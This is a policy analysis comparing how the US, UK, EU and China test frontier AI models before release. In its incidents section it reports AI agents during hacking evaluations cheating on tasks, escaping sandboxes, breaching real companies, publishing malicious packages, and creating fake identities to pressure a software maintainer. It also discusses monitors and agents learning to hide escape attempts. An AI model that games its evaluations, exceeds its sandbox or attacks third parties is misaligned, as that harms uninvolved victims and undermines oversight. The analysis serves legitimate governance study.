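CNCERT's initiative of 18 May sounds closer to that kind of test. The CAC is among the agencies guiding it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative*. The Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo reported that 251 teams from 151 organizations later took part in national trials, using AI to find software flaws, detect attacks and spot suspicious behaviour by agents. These trials may have been part of the same initiative. If so, officials were mainly testing how well AI can defend networks. The results could still give some indication of how useful AI is to attackers, who could use the same models to find flaws.

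The draft standard of 15 July develops the five levels proposed in Framework 2.0. A developer or operator classifies an application by where people use it, what task it does and how capable it is, then grades the likelihood and severity of harm. The application receives the highest level that applies to any of its risks. If a hospital's AI assistant posed a low risk to computer systems but a major risk to patients, the whole application would be graded "major", the fourth of the five levels.

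This rule is better than the single pass mark in the public-launch assessment, but the standard is for applications, and a model that anyone can download has no fixed application to grade until someone builds one.

China Briefing says the deadline for comments is 13 September 2027, and interprets the 14-month consultation as a sign that the committee expects a lot of feedback. The year may be a mistake, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft was published. The draft is a recommended standard, but regulators often use such standards to judge whether companies are obeying binding laws.

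The industry ministry's benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None of these headings is about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The plan lists 31 risks in five categories, as does the standard for the public-launch assessment, so the two lists probably overlap heavily. The benchmark will also include jailbreaks and stress tests, which could make it more demanding than the assessment. Its builders were still recruiting companies and experts when the South China Morning Post reported on it.

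Other official measurement work is about whether AI does its job properly. China is writing national standards and building measurement centres for AI performance in 14 sectors, including healthcare, manufacturing and transport, according to *China standardizes AI testing to push industry from scale to quality* (Li, 2026).

The first compulsory rules relevant to frontier risk may instead be about agents. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, said would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. It could require developers to test whether an agent stays within its limits. How much officials learned about the underlying model would depend on how hard the testers tried to make the agent exceed those limits.

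### Will Beijing decide which models come out?

On 29 June 2026, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that called for "holding the bottom line on AI safety", a tiered approach, and better rules for technology ethics, testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) took this to mean that Beijing "is getting ready to gate model releases".

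This is the interpretation of Trivium, a consultancy. The quoted instructions don't include a ban on releasing a model before it passes a test. Certification can be voluntary, and a tiered system could mean stricter paperwork for powerful models rather than government testing. China already controls the launch of public chatbots through the filing system, so "gating" would be new only if it involved tests of dangerous capabilities or applied to the publication of model weights, which the filing rules probably don't cover.

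Controls on model weights would be a major change for Chinese developers, many of which rely on open releases to win users abroad. In October 2026, Concordia AI concluded that new Chinese export controls on AI did not mean the end of open-weight models. Trivium's prediction could still prove correct, especially if a Chinese model caused serious damage, but the measures published since June suggest that China is more likely to use standards and grading than to require a licence for every release.

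### A comprehensive AI law remains some way off

China's government removed a general AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda and has mostly added AI provisions to existing laws instead. At a press conference on 27 May 2026, where the vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, spoke, officials promised to speed up research on comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI, according to the Chinese industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Officials were therefore still studying such a law rather than proposing a bill.

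Legal scholars have made more specific proposals. In early 2026, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined the fourth version of its model law, which would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" throughout a model's life and take technical measures against catastrophic failures. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law want early-warning systems and accountability for extreme risks. The two groups increasingly share members and ideas, which could help if the government decides to write a law.

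Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University propose a permanent centre for assessing the risks of open-source AI. It would sort models into three tiers by how capable they are and how far they could spread. Liao and Zhang don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capability could change that quickly. This proposal fits China's situation best, because Chinese developers publish so many powerful models and existing rules barely cover their release. To be useful, the centre would need access to a model before its weights were released.

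### What developers have promised

Some Chinese companies joined the international safety commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of them had fulfilled those commitments, although compliance was patchy worldwide. CAICT organized a separate set of promises, which companies repeated under CnAISDA's name at the 2025 World AI Conference with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek did not take part in that second round.

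Thirteen companies made further commitments on agent safety in February 2026. These commitments provide a public standard for judging the companies, but outsiders need published test results to apply it, and so far there are few.

Developers' release decisions may be better evidence. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model had found flaws in widely used software, including the core of the Linux operating system. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once they had the weights.

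A delay like this gives defenders time to fix some of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find first. It doesn't help with flaws that defenders miss, and the company decides how long the delay lasts. Concordia reported in October that Moonshot AI has also limited the use of its Kimi models for offensive hacking.

### Who sees a model before release

Chinese testing bodies have not announced agreements like those that give CAISI and AISI access to unreleased models. CAICT invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company could presumably submit an unreleased model, perhaps even one without safeguards, but doing so appears to be voluntary. China also has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. Testers need no permission to test a model once its developer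 publishes the weights, but they have no access to models that the developer uses only internally.

The Chinese government may know more about models' dangerous capabilities than it publishes. The working group's leaders include officials from a police research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, and either institution could test models in secret, much as the NSA does in the United States. Officials could also informally ask a company for its model while its filing is pending, and the company would have good reason to agree. The CAC's public notices list only completed filings, so outsiders couldn't tell a model that failed a confidential test from one whose developer never applied.

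## Incidents during testing and the rules they prompted

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves, attacked real companies and people during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed such a case between 21 July and 6 August. In October, American agencies recommended ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. Laws that require developers to report incidents mostly apply only to released models or to incidents that cause serious harm, so they probably did not apply to any of the three cases.

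### Why a test can do harm

Testers switch off a model's filters, give it tools and set it hard tasks to find out what it can do. This also makes accidents more likely and more serious.

An agent that can't find the intended solution to a hard task may look for another one. AISI reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that cheats by finding a stored answer only makes its score unreliable, but one that cheats by getting into another company's computers has also broken into that company's systems.

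Testers normally put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from other systems. In April AISI described an agent that identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox and inferred who one of its operators was, despite the testers' initial countermeasures.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI itself ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it used only internally. It had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they downloaded source code. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

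The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI realized about a week later that its own agents were responsible, and by then the FBI knew about the attack, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The two companies first spoke about it around 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

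An internal OpenAI team noticed that agents had reached the open internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours, so even a daily check of the logs might have come too late.

No federal law specifically required OpenAI to disclose the incident. California's law might have, though only on a generous reading.

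### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organizations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at a security company. The victims suffered real attacks, but the instructions make the breaches weaker evidence of how the models would behave if they knew their targets were real.

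The public learned about the earliest of these tests about three months after they took place. Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. No law clearly required OpenAI or Anthropic to publish their findings.

### AISI's own incident

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

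Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. That was much faster than OpenAI's response, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and it acknowledged that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved.

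In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. But agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had correct instructions. AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, about the incident before publishing its report in early August. It also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. No British law specifically required AISI to disclose the incident. Laws on AI incidents elsewhere mostly apply to developers, so they might not cover an accident at an outside tester unless the developer found out and had to report it.

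### The practices of October 2026

CAISI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued their ten practices on 16 October. According to ExecutiveGov, the work began with a NIST workshop in May, before the summer's incidents. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures can be explicit or implicit, but must be meant to limit the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident.

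This definition is much wider than those in the US state laws, because an incident can count even if it harms nobody and involves an unreleased model. It excludes actions that an attacker caused, such as an agent stealing a password because of hidden instructions on a web page. The OpenAI and AISI cases clearly fit. Anthropic's case is less certain, because its models had instructions to attack what they were told was a simulation, but the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error.

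The practices cover five stages:

| Stage | Practices | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Limit what agents can do and train staff to respond |
| Detect | 3–4 | Watch for unexpected activity and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve evidence and shut down the activity |
| Recover | 7 | Check containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8–10 | Tell affected parties, the government and the public |

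The agencies want operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit weak points in their containment. An agent should have only the access its task requires. Where possible, it should run on infrastructure that the operator uses once and then discards, and connect only to approved internet addresses through a monitored gateway. Operators should pay special attention to any route that would let an agent copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved.

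The agencies also warn operators not to rely only on AI systems to watch their agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies depend almost entirely on AI monitors because tests produce so much data. People can't read every log, but they can test the monitors and check the most suspicious cases. The agencies recommend that people verify key facts after an incident and that operators cross-check them with models from a different family.

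Before restarting, operators should confirm that their improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Incidents during training need extra care because an agent penalized every time it visibly broke out of a sandbox might learn to hide its attempts. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that don't make bad behaviour harder to detect, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

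The Vanguard USA reported that an organization should start or resume training, testing or deployment only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This makes it harder for executives to blame a junior engineer afterwards. But "satisfied" is a vague standard, and one risk assessment can cover several runs, so a single approval could have covered all 122 of AISI's runs.

After an incident, the operator should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including the owners of systems it used only to reach another target. The operator should also meet any legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA. Where appropriate, the operator should tell the public as early as feasible.

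The TechRadar piece criticizes the agencies for focusing on AI developers and neglecting victims. This criticism is only partly fair, given the advice on notification, but the article's examples show why clear deadlines would help. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model carried out in May.

The practices could still have some legal effect. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company designed and used its agents reasonably. A developer that ignored them could find it harder to defend a lawsuit. NIST is also considering a new part of its main incident-response guidance to cover AI misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

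### Whether developers have to report

| Jurisdiction | Reporting duty in early December 2026 | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | No general duty for AI control incidents | No |
| California | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes, but few incidents qualify |
| UK | No general duty for AI incidents | No |
| EU | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Doubtful if the model is purely internal |
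| China | Report illegal output from public services | Generally no |

A planned US federal rule would require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The White House was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule would apply to the victim of an attack, so a hospital might have to report a break-in by an unreleased model even if the model's developer did not have to. The AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but under the practices published a week later, reporting control incidents to CAISI and the NSA is voluntary. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

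California's law can cover an unreleased model because its threshold is training compute. But none of the three cases meets the law's test for loss of control, because none caused a known death or injury. OpenAI's case might count as deception against a developer's own controls, since the company was testing hacking rather than trying to provoke an escape, but the behaviour would also have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. The same problem will arise under the New York and Illinois laws.

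In the EU, the duty to report an incident again depends largely on whether the model has reached the market. GPT-5.6 Sol already had outside users in July, but the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face did not. OpenAI's duty to report could therefore depend on how much GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to the attack and whether the harm was serious enough.

The UK has no comparable duty. In October Narayan promised procedures for responding to agent incidents, including ways to contain them and support affected people, according to The Tribune. In China, operators of hacked networks may have to report the breach under general cybersecurity laws. The rules for public AI services exempt research and internal use, so they wouldn't clearly require a developer to report a breach caused by its unreleased agent.

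It would make more sense to base the duty on what an agent does. If an agent gains unauthorized access to someone else's system, the developer or tester should have to notify the victim and the government, whether or not the model is on sale.

### Fewer testers or better containment

The incidents give governments a reason to limit who can test models without safeguards. Each additional tester increases the chance that something goes wrong, and AISI's experience shows that even a well-funded government institute can misjudge the danger. Working with an outside company can also lead to misunderstandings. In a case disclosed on 6 August, a mistake during testing by the security firm Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

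But restricting outside testers wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran that test itself. Such restrictions would also leave only developers able to check their most dangerous models. The White House's September request to delay AISI's access would have reduced outside scrutiny, though officials gave other reasons for it.

Johnson reports that some critics accept outside testing but think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. They ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms have more experience investigating network breaches, but specialist research groups may better understand why a model misbehaved, so a serious incident probably calls for both.

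AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, added tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring to improve containment, and resumed most evaluation activity by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. Tighter controls can make a test less realistic, since a criminal could download any tool and contact anyone. But testers can supply the tools an agent needs without letting it message strangers.

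Testers can also leave some safeguards on. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. A monitor that stops an agent only when it tries to attack a real company would affect the test score much less than a filter that blocks all hacking.

Better containment would matter even more if governments made testing compulsory. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the institute's help in developing common practices but says the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements. Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. eWeek points out that any such law would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. Testing the agent would reveal more about what it could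 do to a real company but would also need much stronger containment.

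## Two model releases followed through the four systems

This section follows two hypothetical models that their developers finish on 1 December 2026 and plan to release on 15 January 2027. One is a closed American model, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and very good at hacking, from a company with an annual turnover of about €2 billion. The other is a Chinese model that is about as good at hacking. Its developer wants to publish the weights as a free download and open a chat service in mainland China on the same day. The section assumes that the rules do not change before the launch.

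### The closed American model

No American law requires the developer to hand over its model before launch. CAISI may test it for hacking, biological and chemical risks under a voluntary agreement, perhaps with reduced safeguards. If the developer also joins the NSA's scheme, the government can have the model until 31 December, and selected partners can then use it for two weeks before the public does. Outsiders don't know how deep the NSA's access would be or what score would make this a covered model. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is also unclear whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

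The company could formally decline all this and launch anyway, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that doing so would be hard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 2 June that the executive order "gets the balance right". Three weeks later, officials were approving the model's early customers one by one, and OpenAI could start with only about 20 partners, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*. OpenAI had expected a staggered launch, but not one this strict. The framework didn't exist yet, so reviews under it may be milder.

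A request can also turn into an order. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the reported jailbreak in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls after the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, which is that the jailbreak revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The developer in this example might face the same choice, with as little agreement about the facts. It also couldn't sue under Executive Order 14409 if the 30-day review took 45 days, because the order's text in the Federal Register gives nobody an enforceable right against the government.

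The developer might therefore hesitate to show CAISI its worst results. S&P Global reported that when members of Congress pressed the head of export controls on who had analysed the risks behind the Anthropic letter, he pointed to CAISI. He didn't say that CAISI had tested that jailbreak, but a company could reasonably worry that information it volunteers to one part of the Commerce Department will lead to a restriction from another.

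The state laws are more predictable. By 15 January, both California and New York will require the company to publish a safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments. Neither state can delay the launch, though an attorney general can sue later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The company should also have an outside safety auditor by 15 January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire one.

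Britain's AISI would probably get the model too, with its cyber filters off, and could test it for autonomy and persuasion as well as hacking and weapons risks. Access would depend on the goodwill of the developer and the US government. If American officials insisted on going first, AISI might have to wait until 31 December, which would leave it about two weeks for testing. The Trump administration has dropped its September request to withhold models but is free to make another.

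An American export order could also block AISI's access, depending on how broadly Commerce wrote it. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone wouldn't affect people who use a model remotely, because the weights never leave the company's servers. British testers working remotely could continue under that kind of order, but one against all foreign access, like the one in June, would stop them. Whatever AISI found, no British official could use a frontier AI law to delay the launch. The institute could advise the company, publish its results and test the model again later.

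Of the four, only the EU would legally require the developer to test this model's hacking ability using a recognized standard. The model was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the EU threshold, so the developer should have notified the Commission well before training ended. If it follows the Code of Practice, it must also assess weapons risks, loss of control and manipulation, normally with outside evaluators. But the developer runs or commissions the tests itself, and the AI Office might not get the full results until 5 February, 15 business days after launch.

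From launch day, but probably not before, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its weights, and run its own tests. It can later restrict or withdraw the model and fine this developer up to €60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The public might see a short summary of the developer's report, or nothing. All this assumes that the company sells the model in Europe. If it served only American customers, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1, European officials would probably have to ask for voluntary access.

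Chinese officials would probably never examine the model, because the filing rules apply only to services for the mainland public and an American company is unlikely to offer a strong hacking model there. If it did, the CAC could decline to complete the filing and have the service blocked. The assessment would check what the chatbot says about Chinese politics, but not how well it can hack.

### The Chinese open-weight model

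In China, the chat service can't open to the public until it has passed its security assessment and the CAC has completed the filing. Publishing the weights probably requires neither step, so if the filing ran late, the company could still publish them on 15 January, before the chat service opened.

Nobody has to test the model's hacking skills for either part of the release. Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT could test them if the developer agreed, and a security agency could do so in secret. The developer might also choose to delay the download, as Z.ai did when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3. The public could look up the chat service's filing number but not its test results.

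The developer would have much the same duties in the EU as its American rival if it placed a model with systemic risk on the market there. But the two models could have similar hacking ability and different training compute. If the Chinese model was trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be above the EU threshold and below the one in the American state laws. If it was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps because the developer had distilled a larger model, it would be below both, and the EU duties would apply only if the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk.

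The AI Office could download the weights on the first day and test them without demanding access. It would still need the developer to disclose its training methods and test results. Nobody knows how well the Commission could collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in Europe. A recall wouldn't remove copies already downloaded.

American and British testers would download the model too. They have no right to see it before its release, and the White House framework leaves out open-weight models. But once they had the weights, they could fine-tune it to remove its refusals and study its internals, which is probably more than they could do with the American model.

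The order of release would matter a great deal. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available before publishing its weights, and CAISI and AISI released their results in between. A similar gap here would give defenders some warning, although no foreign government could stop people from downloading the weights. When everything comes out on the same morning, testers get the model at the same time as any criminals.

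After the download, governments can do little except make attacks less likely to succeed. Executive Order 14409 calls for a Treasury-led clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution is less useful if the attacker lives in a country that won't extradite them.

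AISI would probably publish its findings. CAISI published reports on Chinese models as recently as July, but according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has stopped publishing its research, so Americans might have to rely on the British report.

### The two releases side by side

In the table, G means the answer depends on goodwill, L means it depends on law, and a question mark means it is unknown or legally doubtful. Cells that don't name a model apply to both. The China column applies to the American model only if its developer offers it to the public in mainland China.

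| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | American model: CAISI and the NSA (G). Chinese model: CAISI | AISI, with no statute behind it | AI Office, acting for the Commission (L) | CAC (L) |
| **Legal force** | Government testing is voluntary (G). State laws require the American developer to publish (L) | Voluntary (G) | Binding on both developers (L) | Binding for the chat service (L). Download probably exempt (?) |
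| **Trigger** | American model: the developer's offer (G) and a secret NSA threshold (?). Chinese model: publication of the weights | American model: the developer's offer (G). Chinese model: publication of the weights | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation (L) | A service for the mainland public (L) |
| **Timing** | American model: before release (G). Chinese model: after | American model: before release, if Washington doesn't object (G). Chinese model: after | Developer tests before release (L). Officials can test after (L), perhaps before (?) | Before the chat service opens (L) |
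| **Access** | American model: whatever the developer agrees to (G), with the NSA's access unknown (?). Chinese model: full weights | American model: whatever the developer agrees to (G). Chinese model: full weights | American model: up to the weights, on demand (L). Chinese model: full weights | Developer checks answers and training data (L). Any deeper official access (?) |
| **Risks covered** | Hacking, biology and chemistry at CAISI. Hacking only at the NSA | Hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomy and persuasion | Weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation, plus others the developer identifies | 31 risks, mostly about content. Hacking skill isn't one |
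| **Consequence** | American model: a request to delay (G) or an export order (L, but disputed). Chinese model: no power to stop the release | Advice to the developer (G) | Fine, restriction or withdrawal (L). Little effect on downloaded copies | Chat service can't open, or must suspend (L) |
| **Publication** | American model: the developer's summary (L), government results (?). Chinese model: perhaps a CAISI report (?) | A report, if AISI chooses | A summary, only where necessary (L) | Name and filing number (L) |

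Three factors could explain these differences: whether testing is compulsory, how much technical capacity the state has, and where the developers are based. Four systems are too few to separate their effects cleanly, especially since each factor can affect the others, but none of the three fits all the evidence well.

### Whether testing is compulsory

Mandatory testing should matter most when a developer doesn't want to be tested. Suppose an institute that relies on voluntary access tests 18 of the year's 20 major models. If the developers of the other two stayed away because they expected bad results, the institute may have missed every model it most needed to test, despite covering 90% of the total. A developer that discovered a serious problem just before a promised launch would be even more tempted to stay away.

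The Mythos 5.1 release partly supports this argument. AISI missed a model from a line known for its hacking ability, though there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. Voluntary testing by private firms has the same weakness. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them.

The EU's rules remove some of this freedom. The American developer can't skip a hacking evaluation to avoid an embarrassing result, and if its report looks suspicious, the Commission can run its own tests on the model. The British government can't test a closed model unless the developer agrees.

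Compulsory testing can fail too, typically by becoming a formality. Officials have to process every application, so they check whether the documents are complete. Developers learn what the standard requires and train their models to pass. In September and October, China's CAC completed more than two filings a day, far too many to examine in depth. The Chinese model could pass every check without anyone finding out how well it hacks. In the EU, a developer could submit an impeccable report based on tests that were too easy.

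A government can reduce this danger by having its own testers choose the tasks and change them often, though that makes the process less predictable for companies.

The United States fits this explanation worst. Its federal testing is voluntary, yet it is the only one of the four governments that has publicly forced a frontier model offline over its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Commerce still acted after a report of a much narrower jailbreak.

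Some members of Congress want to write this kind of power into law. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, the law might change the company's position more than the government's, because officials can already cause a delay, while the company would gain a procedure it could read in advance and possibly a way to appeal.

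Knowing whether testing is compulsory therefore helps to predict what happens when a developer is unwilling, but is of little use for predicting which risks anyone tests for or how well they test.

### How much technical capacity the state has

Britain offers the best evidence that technical capacity matters. AISI has no power over either developer, but it would probably give the public the most useful account of both models' hacking abilities. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Its expertise also helps it get voluntary access, because developers learn more from skilled testers.

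The Commission can demand the American model's weights, but its safety unit has a little over 40 people and it hasn't announced any tests under its new powers. Those powers are only four months old, so little can be concluded from the lack of announced tests.

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is also still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world. If an agent books a flight, for example, a tester who checks only the booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made while making it. Even if a law requires the American model to be evaluated as an agent, researchers haven't yet developed a standard method for doing so.

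Other facts count against capacity as the main explanation. CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's budget, yet it has published five detailed evaluations of Chinese models. It has also completed dozens more that it hasn't published, so a tester may have the skill even if it publishes no results. The NSA presumably knows more about hacking than any of the civilian testers, but the public would learn nothing from its test of the American model. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory has already tested models for hacking, self-replication and deception, so a shortage of skills can't be the whole reason the CAC's assessment doesn't include such tests.

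Private assessors may get better access to models than governments do. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. If the American developer did the same, its private assessors might understand the model better than CAISI or AISI could. That would be valuable, but officials would depend on what the assessors were allowed to share and on the company continuing to work with them.

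A government's capacity also depends partly on what it has already decided to test. Britain wanted to know about hacking and weapons risks, so it hired people who could test for them. China's regulator, the CAC, built its assessment around content. More money would help it run that assessment faster, but wouldn't add hacking to the list of risks.

### Where the developers are based

For the closed American model, the developer's location seems to make a large difference. The US government can ask the company to delay a release, help choose its early customers, or issue an export order that affects users worldwide, while the UK and the EU have to react. In the disputes over Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and AISI's access in September, the US government's decision mattered more than what any foreign tester wanted.

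The host government has advantages even without a specific law. The company's executives, staff and computers are mostly within its reach, and the government can be a large customer. A foreign regulator can close its own market, but that is a weak threat if the company never meant to sell the model there. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which a report carried by The Indian Express in October overlooked when it described Britain as having no major AI developers of its own. The London headquarters may partly explain why the one model Narayan named when AISI's access returned was Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

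Hosting developers also gives a government reasons to be lenient with them. The White House seems to have left open-weight models out of its framework partly to avoid slowing American companies. IBTimes UK, citing CNBC, reports that the government and OpenAI have discussed a public stake in the company for more than a year. If the government took a stake, and OpenAI were the developer in this example, officials would be deciding whether to delay a product in which the government had a financial interest.

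Two comparisons suggest that where developers are based doesn't generally explain the differences between the systems. The United States and China both host leading developers, but the United States tests models' hacking abilities in secret, while China checks what chatbots say before they open to the public. The EU hosts few frontier developers, yet it has given its officials the widest written rights of access. Companies have a reason to comply because the EU's market is large and few of them want to give up European customers.

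The downloadable Chinese model is an even harder case. China's government is the only one that could realistically stop the release before the weights spread abroad, yet its published rules regulate the chat service and mostly not the download. This suggests that having the developer at home is not enough to produce strict testing.
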